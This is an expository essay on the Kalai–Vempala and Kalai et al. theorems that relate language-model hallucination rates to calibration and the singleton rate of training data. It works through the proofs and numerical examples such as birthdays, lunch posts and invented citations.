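The standard example of calibration is a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains about 30 percent of the time. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to language models by grouping together all statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if, for every group, it is as likely as the source to produce a statement from that group.

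For example, suppose there are only four statements, of which Z is false:

| Statement | Probability in the source | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|
| W | 50% | 40% |
| X | 30% | 40% |
| Y | 20% | 10% |
| Z | 0% | 10% |

The model groups W with X, and Y with Z. The source and the model both give the first pair a total probability of 80 percent and the second pair 20 percent, so the model is calibrated, although all four of its individual probabilities are wrong. Z is false, but the model gives it the same probability as Y, 10 percent, so one in ten of the model's statements is false.

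Let *p*(*y*) be the probability of statement *y* in the source and *g*(*y*) its probability in the model. Divide the statements into groups, and spread each group's total source probability evenly over its statements. Each statement in a group *B* then gets *p*(*B*)/|*B*|, where *p*(*B*) is the group's total and |*B*| is the number of statements in it. Kalai and Vempala call the result a coarsening of *p*, and they define a calibrated model as one whose *g* equals some coarsening of *p*.

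Calibration is a weak requirement. A model that gives every statement the same probability is calibrated, because all the statements form one group, and the model and the source both give that group a total probability of 100 percent. Such a model writes falsehoods almost all the time. A perfect copy of the source is also calibrated, and it never writes a falsehood. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a learner with a finite corpus could produce a perfect copy only by correctly guessing everything the corpus left out.

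Miscalibration measures how far a model falls short:

miscalibration = ½ Σ |*p*(*B*) − *g*(*B*)|,

where the sum runs over the groups of equal probability. If the model in the table gave W and X 45 percent each and Y and Z 5 percent each, its totals would be 90 and 10 percent instead of 80 and 20, and its miscalibration would be 10 percentage points.

A real model gives almost every statement a slightly different probability, so grouping statements by exact probability would leave each in its own group, and only a perfect copy of the source would count as calibrated. Kalai and Vempala therefore also allow wider groups, which collect statements of similar probability and each cover about the same share of the model's output. The miscalibration then also includes differences between the model's probabilities inside a group. The theorem holds for any number of groups, but the number affects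 the miscalibration, and with only one group, the uniform guesser is the only calibrated model.

The definition concerns statements because we would learn little about truth from calibration about words. Trigram models, an old type that predicts each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated about words, but they produce few false statements only because they mostly produce gibberish. However, a statement's probability is the total probability of all the ways of wording it, which Kalai and Vempala concede is infeasible to compute for many models.

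There is nevertheless good reason to expect pretraining to bring a model close to calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a short argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Take a group of statements, multiply the model's probability for each by a factor slightly above one, and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 100 percent again. The pretraining loss, the penalty that pretraining is meant to minimize, then changes at a rate equal to the model's total probability for the group minus the source's. If the two totals differ, a small adjustment in the right direction will lower the loss, so good training should already have made that adjustment.

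Kalai and colleagues apply this argument only to the group of statements whose probability exceeds a certain threshold, but the calculation is the same for any fixed group. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make such adjustments, and that the loss reflects the source and not just the particular corpus. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) provides some direct evidence. It found that base models were well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, even though training had scored them only on individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. It tested a different form of calibration, on four sets of questions, so it supports Kalai and Vempala's assumption but doesn't measure the quantity they use.

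### Sparsity and regularity

A calibrated model could avoid writing falsehoods if it could work out which unseen statements are true. Kalai and Vempala make two assumptions that rule this out.

Sparsity means plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths. Formally, the number of true statements is at most e^(−*s*) times the number of false ones, where a larger *s* means truths are rarer. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones (ignoring leap years), so for birthdays e^(−*s*) is 1/364. More detailed statements have more ways to be false. If a person might have eaten any of 100 foods at any of 1,000 places, there are 99,999 false accounts of the meal for every true one.

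Regularity means that, given the corpus, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability in the source. The source can still have a long tail. For example, suppose we choose a fixed number of statements at random to be true and assign them the frequencies of a Zipf distribution in random order. Both parts of regularity then hold, because nothing about an unseen statement indicates whether it is true or how common it would be.

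Together, the two assumptions make every unseen statement almost certainly false. Das and Srivastava prove this in a few lines. Suppose there are at most *K* true statements, and the corpus leaves |*U*| statements unseen. By regularity, each unseen statement has the same probability *q* of being true, so the expected number of unseen truths is *q* × |*U*|. This can't exceed *K*, and therefore

*q* ≤ *K*/|*U*| ≤ e^(−*s*).

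The last step uses sparsity and the fact that every false statement is unseen, since the corpus contains only truths.

Regularity is the assumption that most limits a model's chance of being right about something new. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that under this assumption a model has essentially no chance of making a discovery, whereas in science, known patterns make some unseen statements much more plausible than others.

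Even birthdays are not perfectly regular, because once the corpus gives a person's birthday, the other 364 dates are certainly false for that person, while any date remains possible for someone the corpus never mentions. Kalai and Vempala therefore prove a version of the theorem that allows an unseen statement to be up to *r* times as likely to be true as the average unseen statement. The same limit applies to its expected probability in the source.

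Their example is a world in which every person eats one random food at one random place each day. If the corpus covers half of these meals, about half of the unseen statements are certainly false, because they concern meals whose details the learner already knows. The rest are almost twice as likely to be true as the average unseen statement, so *r* is just under 2. As the corpus covers more of the meals, *r* grows because fewer unseen statements could still be true.

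### The bound in numbers

For a sparse and regular world, Kalai and Vempala prove that any learning method will, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a model for which

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−*s*)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/*n*).

The hallucination rate is the probability that the next document the model writes contains a falsehood. For the singleton rate, each document counts as one sample. The source and the corpus are both random, and the inequality fails with probability at most δ over their draw.

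The bound needs its last two terms to hold with high confidence. The term with e^(−*s*) allows for the small probability that the model gives to unseen truths and for a small error from the way calibration groups statements. The term with *n* allows for the possible gap between the singleton rate and the missing mass in this particular corpus. For 99 percent confidence, δ is 0.01, so the e^(−*s*) term is 300 times the ratio of truths to falsehoods, and the *n* term is about 6.2/√*n*.

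Suppose a corpus has a million documents and a singleton rate of 20 percent, there are a million falsehoods for every truth, and the model's miscalibration is 2 percentage points. The sparsity term is then 0.03 points and the last term is 0.62 points. With 99 percent confidence, at least 17 percent of the documents the model writes contain a falsehood. With a billion documents, the last term would shrink to 0.02 points, and miscalibration would account for nearly all the difference between the singleton rate and the bound.

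The bound is much less informative for bare birthdays. With 364 falsehoods for every truth, the sparsity term at 99 percent confidence is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, so the theorem gives no positive lower bound unless the singleton rate is above 82 percent. At 90 percent confidence, the term falls to about 8 points. The term is so large because of a crude step in the proof, since a guess about an unseen person's birthday is still wrong 364 times in 365. A later version of the theorem, for models that answer questions, has a much smaller term.

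If regularity holds only up to a factor of *r*, the sparsity term grows by the same factor. A weaker version of the bound covers worlds where unseen statements are equally likely to be true but may have different expected probabilities in the source. Its sparsity term is *n* times as large, so it is useful only when the number of falsehoods per truth is much larger than the number of documents.

Kalai and Vempala also apply the bound separately to several kinds of facts. With *k* kinds, the sparsity term becomes *k* times as large, and the 6 inside the logarithm becomes 6*k*. All the rates are shares of the whole corpus or the whole output. For example, if a tenth of all documents describe a lunch, and half of those lunches are singletons, the singleton rate for lunches is 5 percent. The theorem then implies that false descriptions of lunches make up at least about 5 percent of a calibrated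 model's output. If a tenth of the model's output describes lunches, at least about half of those descriptions are false.

### How the proof works

The proof begins by changing the order of the random draws. Originally, we draw a source and then draw a corpus from it. Each pair of source and corpus has the same probability if we instead draw the corpus first and then pick a source from those that could have produced it, giving more weight to the ones that fit it better. In this order, the learner builds its model from the corpus before we pick the source, so the model can depend on the source only through the corpus.

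**A calibrated model puts probability on unseen statements.** Suppose no group contains both seen and unseen statements. The unseen statements then fill whole groups, and a calibrated model gives each group the same total probability as the source does. Its total for unseen statements therefore equals the missing mass. If the model is not calibrated, this total can fall below the missing mass by at most the miscalibration.

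Groups that contain both seen and unseen statements complicate this. Suppose a group contains one seen statement with a probability of 10 percent in the source and one unseen statement with 20 percent. A calibrated model gives each 15 percent, so the unseen statement's probability falls from 20 percent to 15. If this happened often, a calibrated model could give unseen statements much less total probability than the missing mass.

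Regularity limits the loss because the learner can't tell which unseen statements have a high probability in the source. On average, the |*U*| unseen statements share the missing mass equally, so each has at most 1/|*U*|. A group with *a* seen statements and *b* unseen ones therefore has at most *b*/|*U*| of unseen probability on average. Spreading it evenly over the group moves a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of it to the seen statements, which is less than *a*/|*U*| in total. Summed over all groups, this is at most the number of seen statements divided by the number of unseen ones. Every seen statement is true and every false statement is unseen, so that ratio is at most the ratio of true to false statements, which is at most e^(−*s*).

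**Nearly all of that probability is on falsehoods.** Each unseen statement has the same probability of being true, which is at most e^(−*s*). The expected share of the model's probability that falls on truths is therefore the same whether the model puts it all on one birthday for one unseen person or spreads it over everyone. So on average, the model gives unseen truths at most e^(−*s*) in total.

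**The singleton rate replaces the missing mass.** Each of the two steps above loses at most e^(−*s*) on average, so the hallucination rate falls below the missing mass minus the miscalibration by at most 2e^(−*s*) on average. To get a guarantee for a single draw, Kalai and Vempala use Markov's inequality, which says that a quantity that is never negative exceeds ten times its average at most one time in ten, and likewise for other multiples. They allow this step to fail with probability 2δ/3, which turns 2e^(−*s*) into 3e^(−*s*)/δ. The step is crude because it must cover every way the shortfall could vary around its average, and this makes the bound weak for birthdays.

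The proof first uses singletons here, when Kalai and Vempala replace the unknown missing mass with its Good–Turing estimate, the singleton rate. They allow this step to fail with the remaining probability of δ/3, and it weakens the bound by √(6 ln(6/δ)/*n*). If we knew the missing mass, we could skip this step and state the theorem without mentioning singletons. The proof does not assume that the model has forgotten a singleton or gets one wrong.

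### A model that stores everything

Kalai and Vempala also describe a simple model that comes close to the bound. It stores every statement in the corpus and measures the singleton rate. It then divides a total probability equal to the singleton rate equally among the statements it has not seen, and the remaining probability equally among those it has.

Suppose the ten statements about the birthdays of A to F, which have a singleton rate of 40 percent, came from a population of 1,000 people. There are 365,000 possible birthday statements, and the corpus contains six of them. In 60 percent of its responses, the model recites one of these six, choosing each equally often. It makes no errors in these responses, even about C, D, E and F, whose birthdays appear only once in the corpus. In the other 40 percent, it picks one of the remaining 364,994 statements at random. Of these, 994 are true,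 one for each person the corpus doesn't mention, and the other 364,000 are false. The hallucination rate is therefore 0.4 × 364,000/364,994, or 39.9 percent.

This model sometimes contradicts its own corpus, for example by giving A a second birthday. Correcting that fault would not lower its hallucination rate. If the model gave no probability to the false dates for A to F and divided the 40 percent among the other 994 people, it would still be wrong 364 times in 365 when it wrote about them, so the rate would still be 39.9 percent.

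The model gives the unseen statements a total probability equal to the singleton rate, so its hallucination rate never exceeds that rate. Its statements fall into at most two groups, seen and unseen, which means its miscalibration is at most the gap between the singleton rate and the missing mass. That gap is almost always small for a large corpus. The bound is therefore close to the best possible, because this model is a counterexample to any claim that calibrated models in general must hallucinate at a rate well above the singleton rate. The construction works for every collection of possible sources, even those that are neither sparse nor regular.

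This is still a poor language model, because it mentions A as rarely as C although A appeared four times as often in the corpus. A model could predict better and stay calibrated by giving A more probability. But in a sparse and regular world, its hallucination rate would still not be much below the singleton rate, because the theorem applies to that model too.

Forgetting can't explain these errors, because the model in this construction recalls its corpus perfectly and every falsehood it writes is a statement the corpus did not contain. A model that also forgot its singletons would do no better. To stay calibrated, it would still have to give unseen statements their share of the probability, and it would have fewer true statements to write the rest of the time.

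### Lunches and publications

Kalai and Vempala apply the bound to two kinds of statements. The first is posts about who ate what, when, where and why. In their example, a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" is useful because people often write those words next. But when a model uses the same probabilities to write a complete post, it will usually describe a lunch that never happened.

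Posts like this seldom repeat. Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of them occur exactly once, so about half of the lunches that a calibrated model generates should be false. Their world of random meals can produce such a corpus if 4,000 people each eat one meal a day for a year, choosing among 100 foods and 1,000 places, and the corpus contains a million posts about randomly chosen meals. About half of the posts then appear exactly once, and about half of the meals are missing from the corpus. With *r* just under 2, the sparsity term and the last term are each 0.6 percentage points, so the hallucination rate is at least about 49 percent, minus any miscalibration.

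Real lunches are more predictable. Some people eat the same lunch in the same place every day, so a model that learned their habits could be right about meals it had never read about. Kalai and Vempala exclude these people from the example because their lunches are too systematic.

Their other case, the titles of books and articles, leads to the opposite conclusion. Authors want people to know about their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on the author's CV, on a university's web pages and in several indexes. Only very recent papers should be singletons. The missing mass is therefore small, and a calibrated model rarely has to invent titles. Kalai and colleagues add a simpler case, the capitals of countries. Nearly all capitals appear many times in any large corpus, and models rarely get them wrong.

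Yet models are well known for inventing references. In 2023, a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting citations to cases a chatbot had made up. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that between 11.4 percent (GPT-5-mini) and 56.8 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5) of their references were not real. These rates are consistent with the theorem, since a lower bound close to zero allows any higher rate, but the errors need another explanation. Kalai and Vempala suggested that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles alongside everything else. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues suggested more generally that a neural network is a less reliable way to store titles than a database.

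An experiment in Niimi's *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this kind of explanation. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper at all. Among the real papers, those with more citations had more accurate references. Accuracy began to change at around 90 citations, and the model reproduced references almost word for word only above about 1,200.

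Citation counts are only a rough guide to how often a paper appears in the training data, which OpenAI has not published, but a paper with dozens of citations has probably appeared many times. If the model gets such a paper's details wrong, it probably failed to store or retrieve them, rather than the details being missing from its training data. GPT-4.1 has also been post-trained as an assistant, and Niimi's prompt asked for exactly five papers per topic. This may have encouraged guessing, although the prompt also told the model to leave a field blank if it was unsure.

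Niimi's results also show why it matters what counts as a fact. The model learned titles and first authors from fewer repetitions than it needed for journals, volumes and page numbers. People often mention a paper by its title and author alone, so a complete reference might occur only once in a corpus that contains the title hundreds of times. The singleton rate could then be much higher for complete references than for titles, and calibration could explain some of the errors in volumes and page numbers even if it can't explain the invented titles.

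The two cases also call for different remedies. Kalai and Vempala point out that a model could avoid inventing titles by consulting a database of publications while writing, even one compiled entirely from the model's own training data. But a similar database of lunches would not contain the meals that nobody had recorded.

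## Does the bound survive when a model is asked questions and may decline to answer?

Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers a model that writes without a prompt, and it doesn't account for a model saying "I don't know". In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proved a version for models that are asked questions and may decline to answer. A calibrated model must still err at about the singleton rate, even if its training data contain no errors and include many admissions of ignorance.

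No theorem of this kind can hold for every model, because some models never err. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and neither does one that only repeats sentences from an error-free corpus. But pretraining aims to match the probabilities of the source, and neither model does. Like the 2024 bound, the new one subtracts a term for this mismatch, and for both models the term is large enough to cancel the rest of the bound.

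### Turning a writer into a judge

Kalai and colleagues begin with a simpler task than generating text, in which a classifier must decide whether a statement is valid. Half of the test statements come from the source and are therefore valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from all possible errors.

Any language model can do this task without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. Let *V* be the number of valid statements and *E* the number of possible errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and otherwise rejects it. The accepted statements are the model's confident ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that

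model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − *V*/*E* − δ.

The model's error rate is the probability that it writes an error. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to its confident statements and the total that the source gives to the same statements. (In the 2024 bound, the letter δ stood for the probability that the bound fails. Here it measures miscalibration.)

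The proof deals separately with the classifier's two kinds of mistake. When the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/*E*, but the error makes up only 1/(2*E*) of the test. The model therefore writes the accepted errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

Now suppose the classifier rejects some valid statements, and that these make up 30 percent of what the source produces and so 15 percent of the test. Because the source produces only valid statements, it gives everything the classifier rejects a total probability of 30 percent. The model's total probability for the rejected statements can differ from this by at most δ. Valid statements account for at most *V*/*E* of the model's total, because there are only *V* of them and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/*E*. The model therefore gives rejected errors a total probability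 of at least 30 percent minus *V*/*E* minus δ. The 30 percent is twice the 15 percent that these mistakes add to the classifier's error rate. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

A single unknown birthday shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the corpus never mentions a person, the source always gives a date, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the test, so its error rate is one half. By the inequality, the model's error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7 percent, which is about twice the classifier's.

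The same argument works with prompts. *V* becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question, and *E* becomes the smallest number of wrong ones. The inequality holds for every model and every error-free source, whether or not the facts are arbitrary.

A classifier can also fail because the model can't represent a pattern in the data. For questions with exactly one valid response out of *C* choices, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound without a calibration term. The model's error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/*C*) times the lowest error rate that any classifier built from that type of model could reach. For example, a trigram model might have to complete "She lost it and was completely out of", and the same sentence about a man, with either "her mind" or "his mind". It uses only the last two words, "out of", in both cases, so no classifier built from it can do better than chance, and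 the model must be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence doesn't have this limitation.

Letter counting is a similar case. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. These errors are unrelated to singletons and a better model removes them, whereas for arbitrary facts the data limit the classifier.

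### Questions with arbitrary answers

Kalai and colleagues connect the classifier to the singleton rate by defining a set of questions. Each question has a fixed probability of coming up and a list of possible answers. The correct answer is chosen uniformly at random from the list, independently of the other questions. When a question comes up, the source gives the correct answer with some fixed probability and otherwise responds "I don't know". Both responses count as valid, and every other answer on the list is an error. The learner receives *N* questions with the source's responses.

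The learner may be given all information about this world except the correct answers, including, for example, that some people absent from its training data are much more famous than others. The basic form of regularity excludes such information and also conflicts with the new model, in which each person has only one birthday.

A singleton is now a question that the training data answer exactly once. Abstentions don't count as answers, so a question that comes up five times, with one date and four responses of "I don't know", is a singleton. They do count towards *N*, the denominator of the singleton rate. The theorem states that for any learning method, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

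error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

The second term has a 2 because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for random variation in the sample and in the draw of the correct answers.

As in the 2024 proof, Kalai and colleagues change the order of the random draws. The model can't depend on answers it never saw, so they treat those answers as drawn after training. By then the classifier has already accepted or rejected each date for a person whose birthday is missing from the data. Rejecting a date is a mistake only if it turns out to be the true one, which has probability 1/365, and the true date carries half of the test's weight for that person. Accepting a date is a mistake if it turns out to be false, which has probability 364/365, but each false date carries only 1/364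 of the other half. Either way, the expected error is 1/730 per date, or one half over all 365 dates.

On questions with no answer in the training data, every classifier is wrong half the time on average. These questions therefore contribute half their probability to the classifier's error rate, and the reduction doubles this to their full probability. That is the missing mass, here the probability that the next sample answers a question with no answer in the training data. The singleton rate is used only to estimate it. The Good–Turing guarantees do not account for abstentions, so Kalai and colleagues treat every "I don't know" as the same item, which changes the number of singletons by at most one.

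As in 2024, there is a calibrated model that stores everything in its training data and nearly reaches the bound. When it gets a question that the data never answered, it declines as often as the source would and otherwise picks an answer at random. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≤ singleton rate − (singleton rate)/(largest number of wrong answers + 1) + 13/√*N*.

All of this model's errors are on questions that the data never answered.

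In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version of the paper under a new title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The title reflects the paper's other argument, that tests reward guessing when they give no credit for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues renumbered the theorem and moved its proof to a supplement, but both bounds and their constants are the same as in 2025.

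### The bound for birthdays

A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term of the lower bound is 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points. The sampling term depends on *N*. The table shows the results for a singleton rate of 20 percent and a δ of zero. The figures are calculated from the published formulas, not measured on any model.

| Birthday samples | Sampling term | Lower bound for any calibrated model | Upper bound for the model that stores every answer |
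|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 points | none | 33% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |

With 10,000 samples, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the singleton rate is above 90 percent. With 100 million samples, it puts the lowest possible error rate of a calibrated model between about 18 and 20 percent.

The first column has to count birthday samples, not all the documents in a corpus. The second term depends on the question with the fewest wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a single such question in the mix makes the term 2, or 200 percentage points, which leaves no useful bound. The theorem therefore has to be applied to one kind of question at a time, with *N*, the singleton rate and δ all measured on that kind alone.

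For birthdays, the new bound is a large improvement on the 2024 bound. At the same 99 percent confidence, the sparsity term lowers the earlier bound by about 82 points, compared with 0.55 for the corresponding term in the new bound. The earlier term is large because the proof relies on Markov's inequality. In the new model, people's birthdays are independent of each other, so lucky and unlucky guesses about many unseen people largely cancel out. Kalai and colleagues can therefore use Hoeffding's inequality, which is much sharper for sums of independent terms, and the corresponding term then depends on the confidence level only through a logarithm.

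The 2025 bound has a sampling term about 20 times as large as the 2024 bound's. With a million samples and a million falsehoods for every truth, the 2024 bound drops by about 0.65 points in total, apart from miscalibration, while the 2025 bound drops by 11.8. The 2024 bound is therefore still more useful for statements like the posts about lunch.

### Declining to answer as a form of miscalibration

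The theorem covers models that can decline, but a calibrated model can't decline every time it doesn't know the answer. Suppose the source answers 60 percent of birthday questions and declines the rest. A model that always declines gives "I don't know" a probability of 100 percent, while the source gives it 40 percent, so δ is 60 percentage points. The singleton rate can't exceed 60 percent, because only 60 percent of the samples contain an answer. The lower bound is therefore zero or less, which is consistent with the model never making an error.

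A more useful model copies the source on every question that its data answered and declines all the others. It too never errs. If the missing mass is 20 percent, all of this model's responses are confident, but they account for only 80 percent of the source's responses, since the model never saw the other 20 percent. Its δ is therefore 20 points, equal to the missing mass. If it declined only half of the questions that the source answers but its data did not, and guessed evenly among the dates on the other half, δ would fall to 10 points and the error rate would rise to about 10 percent. Each point of error that a model avoids by declining more often than the source adds a point to δ.

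Kalai and colleagues reject the conjecture, which they call natural, that putting more admissions of ignorance into the training data would solve the problem. The abstentions in a corpus record what its writers didn't know, which has no particular connection with what the model hasn't seen. A model that imitates them learns how often writers decline each question. It therefore answers less often overall, and its errors become a smaller share of its responses, but its answers needn't be more reliable. If a model declines 40 percent of all questions and answers 20 percent wrongly, a third of its answers are false.

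Kalai and Vempala remark that writers seldom begin to state a fact and then admit that they don't know it. A base model trained on ordinary text is therefore unlikely to do so either.

### Why pretraining shrinks the gap

The bound matters only if δ is small in practice. The rescaling argument that pretraining brings a model close to calibration applies directly to δ, because δ is the slope of the loss as one rescales the probabilities of the model's confident statements. The loss is cross-entropy, the average of −ln *g*(*x*) over samples *x* from the source, where *g*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to *x*.

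Let *T* be the set of the model's confident statements, with total probability *g*(*T*) in the model and *p*(*T*) in the source. Multiply the model's probability for everything in *T* by a factor *s*, then divide all the probabilities by their new total, which is 1 − *g*(*T*) + *s* × *g*(*T*). The loss becomes

original loss − *p*(*T*) ln *s* + ln(1 − *g*(*T*) + *s* × *g*(*T*)).

At *s* = 1, which leaves the model unchanged, the slope of this expression is *g*(*T*) − *p*(*T*), and its absolute value is δ. If the model assigns its confident statements a probability of 70 percent and the source assigns them 80 percent, the slope is −0.1, so raising *s* slightly above 1 lowers the loss. With prompts, Kalai and colleagues rescale the responses to each question separately, using the same factor for every question, and get the same result.

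The argument is weaker for small gaps. In the case without prompts, the expression above implies that the best choice of *s* lowers the loss by at least 2δ². In the example, it lowers the loss by 0.026. With a gap of one percentage point, the guaranteed reduction is only 0.0002, whereas guessing a birthday at random gives a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9. Training therefore puts strong pressure on a model to remove a large gap but very little to remove a small one. That hardly matters when the singleton rate is 20 percent, but it could when the rate is 1 percent.

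The argument concerns loss on the source, so it doesn't cover a model that recites its corpus. Such a model can do very well on the training data and has a δ of about zero when measured there, but its δ on the source equals the missing mass. Kalai and colleagues point out that an auditor could estimate δ by comparing how often training samples and the model's own output exceed the threshold. The auditor would need fresh samples from the source, rather than training samples, to detect a model that recites.

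Apart from that, a small δ is a modest requirement. δ depends on one threshold, while the miscalibration in the 2024 bound adds up differences over many groups of statements. When each group contains statements of exactly equal probability, δ cannot exceed that miscalibration, because the confident statements consist of whole groups.

Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam as evidence that base models are calibrated. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. The charts support the general argument, but they don't give the value of δ for birthdays, because choosing among four options differs from answering an open question.

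### Twenty percent of what?

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an example that has become a popular summary of it. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, one expects base models to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. This does not imply that a chatbot will get one birthday in five wrong, or that it will get wrong the birthdays that appear only once in its training data.

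The 20 percent has to be a share of the training samples. Suppose a corpus gives the birthdays of 20,000 people once each and those of another 80,000 people at least twice each, 50 times on average. A fifth of these people's birthdays are singletons, but the corpus has 4.02 million samples, so the singleton rate is 0.5 percent. The sampling term for a corpus of this size is about 6 percentage points, so the theorem gives no positive lower bound.

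The prediction also applies only to base models. The *Nature* version keeps the example and refers to "pretrained models", which a reader could take to include finished assistants, since developers pretrain those too. The theorem allows an assistant with a large δ to do much better. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain when uncertain.

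Finally, the theorem assumes that users ask about people as often as the training data mention them. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and add that one may expect even more errors when it fails, but that depends on what people ask. In the earlier example, the ten statements about A to F were drawn from a population of 1,000 and had a singleton rate of 40 percent. If users pick people from that population at random, 99.4 percent of their questions will be about someone the corpus never mentions, and a model that always guesses will get nearly all of those wrong. If users ask only about A, the same model could make no errors at all. The error rate that users see can therefore be far above or far below the singleton rate, even for a perfectly calibrated base model.

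### How much the rate depends on the assumptions

In their analysis of the 2024 theorem, Das and Srivastava distinguish the conclusion that a calibrated model must state some falsehoods from the stronger conclusion that it states them at a rate close to the missing mass. This distinction is also useful here. The stronger conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements have the same expected probability. The weaker 2024 bound does not need this assumption, but by their analysis it becomes vacuous for birthdays after about 364 documents.

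The 2025 theorem avoids this problem for questions like birthdays. It allows some unseen people to come up far more often than others, and assumes only that how often a person comes up doesn't depend on their birthday. But its error rate still depends on assuming that every possible answer to an unseen question is equally likely. The coin-toss step in the proof fails if the corpus contains hints. If a learner could narrow an unseen person's birthday to two dates, its error rate when it guessed would fall from 99.7 percent to 50 percent.

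## Can a model be right about facts it never saw?

The bounds apply only when the corpus contains no evidence about the facts it leaves out. For this reason, Kalai and Vempala exclude numerical comparisons from their set of statements. They find no statistical reason for a model to err on systematic facts, however high the singleton rate. Theorems also follow from rules, so the bounds don't conflict with the AI-assisted results of 2026 that Uzunoglu and colleagues mention, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a blowup of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

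Kalai and colleagues describe arbitrary facts as having no succinct pattern. They relate this to the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which determines roughly how many examples a learner needs in the worst case. The dimension is the size of the largest set of statements for which every combination of true and false is possible. For birthdays, it equals the number of people, because the statement "born on 1 January" could be true of any combination of people, but two dates can't both be true of the same person. If a learner only has to choose among 1,000 candidate rules, the dimension is at most 9 however many statements the rules cover, because ten statements have 1,024 combinations, more than 1,000 rules can produce.

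A rule is useless to a learner that can't compute it, as in Feldman's example of labels built by cryptographers. Kalai and colleagues show that their inequality also covers requests to decrypt a message without the key, so a model that answers such requests will make errors much as it does when asked for people's birthdays.

A model also has to distinguish facts it can work out from facts it can't. Kalai and Vempala compare a made-up book title with the inequality 17 < 124,398, supposing that nobody has ever written down either. People know they can work out the inequality themselves but can't get a real title by making one up. Kalai and Vempala think language models may also be able to represent this difference.

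### Facts that are partly predictable

Many facts are partly arbitrary and partly systematic. Someone who usually has soup for lunch probably had soup last Tuesday. One fact can also imply another. A post about a woman's sandwich at a particular restaurant implies that she has eaten there, even if no document says so. Kalai and Vempala concede that regularity may fail for facts that are even mildly systematic.

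Names are the best-studied clue. *E-BERT* (2019) examined BERT, an early language model, on LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank test of factual knowledge. When asked for a person's native language, BERT often gave the one their name suggested. This was often correct, since many people with Italian-sounding names speak Italian. The paper therefore introduced a version of LAMA without the questions whose answers could be guessed from names. According to *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), this reduced the test from about 40,000 questions to 32,000.

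*A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists the scores of six models on both versions. The models lost 44 to 55 percent of their original scores on one part of the test and 21 to 33 percent on another. These models are old, but the comparison shows that a correct answer doesn't prove that a model has stored the fact.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, looked at 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, another early model, completed correctly in a standard dataset. They judged that 510 of these answers, or 42 percent, probably relied on shallow clues such as names. They also asked three models about invented people. For each model, they collected more than 8,000 prompts that it answered plausibly and consistently across rewordings. A clue can thus lead a model to a correct answer about a real person absent from its training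 data, and to an equally confident answer about someone who doesn't exist.

### What a clue is worth

Suppose a parish baptized every child within ten days of birth. The corpus gives a person's baptism date but not their birthday, and the ten possible birthdays are equally likely. The baptism date rules out 355 of the 365 days of the year, but a model's best guess is still wrong nine times in ten.

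The table shows the effect of such clues if every unseen person has one. It assumes a missing mass of 20 percent and a calibrated model that gives a date whenever one of these people comes up. The last column gives *r*, which is how many times more likely the most plausible unseen statement is to be true than the average unseen statement.

| Dates still possible | Chance that a guess is wrong | False statements as a share of output | *r* |
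|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 99.7% | 19.9% | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 18% | 36.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 182.5 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 365 |

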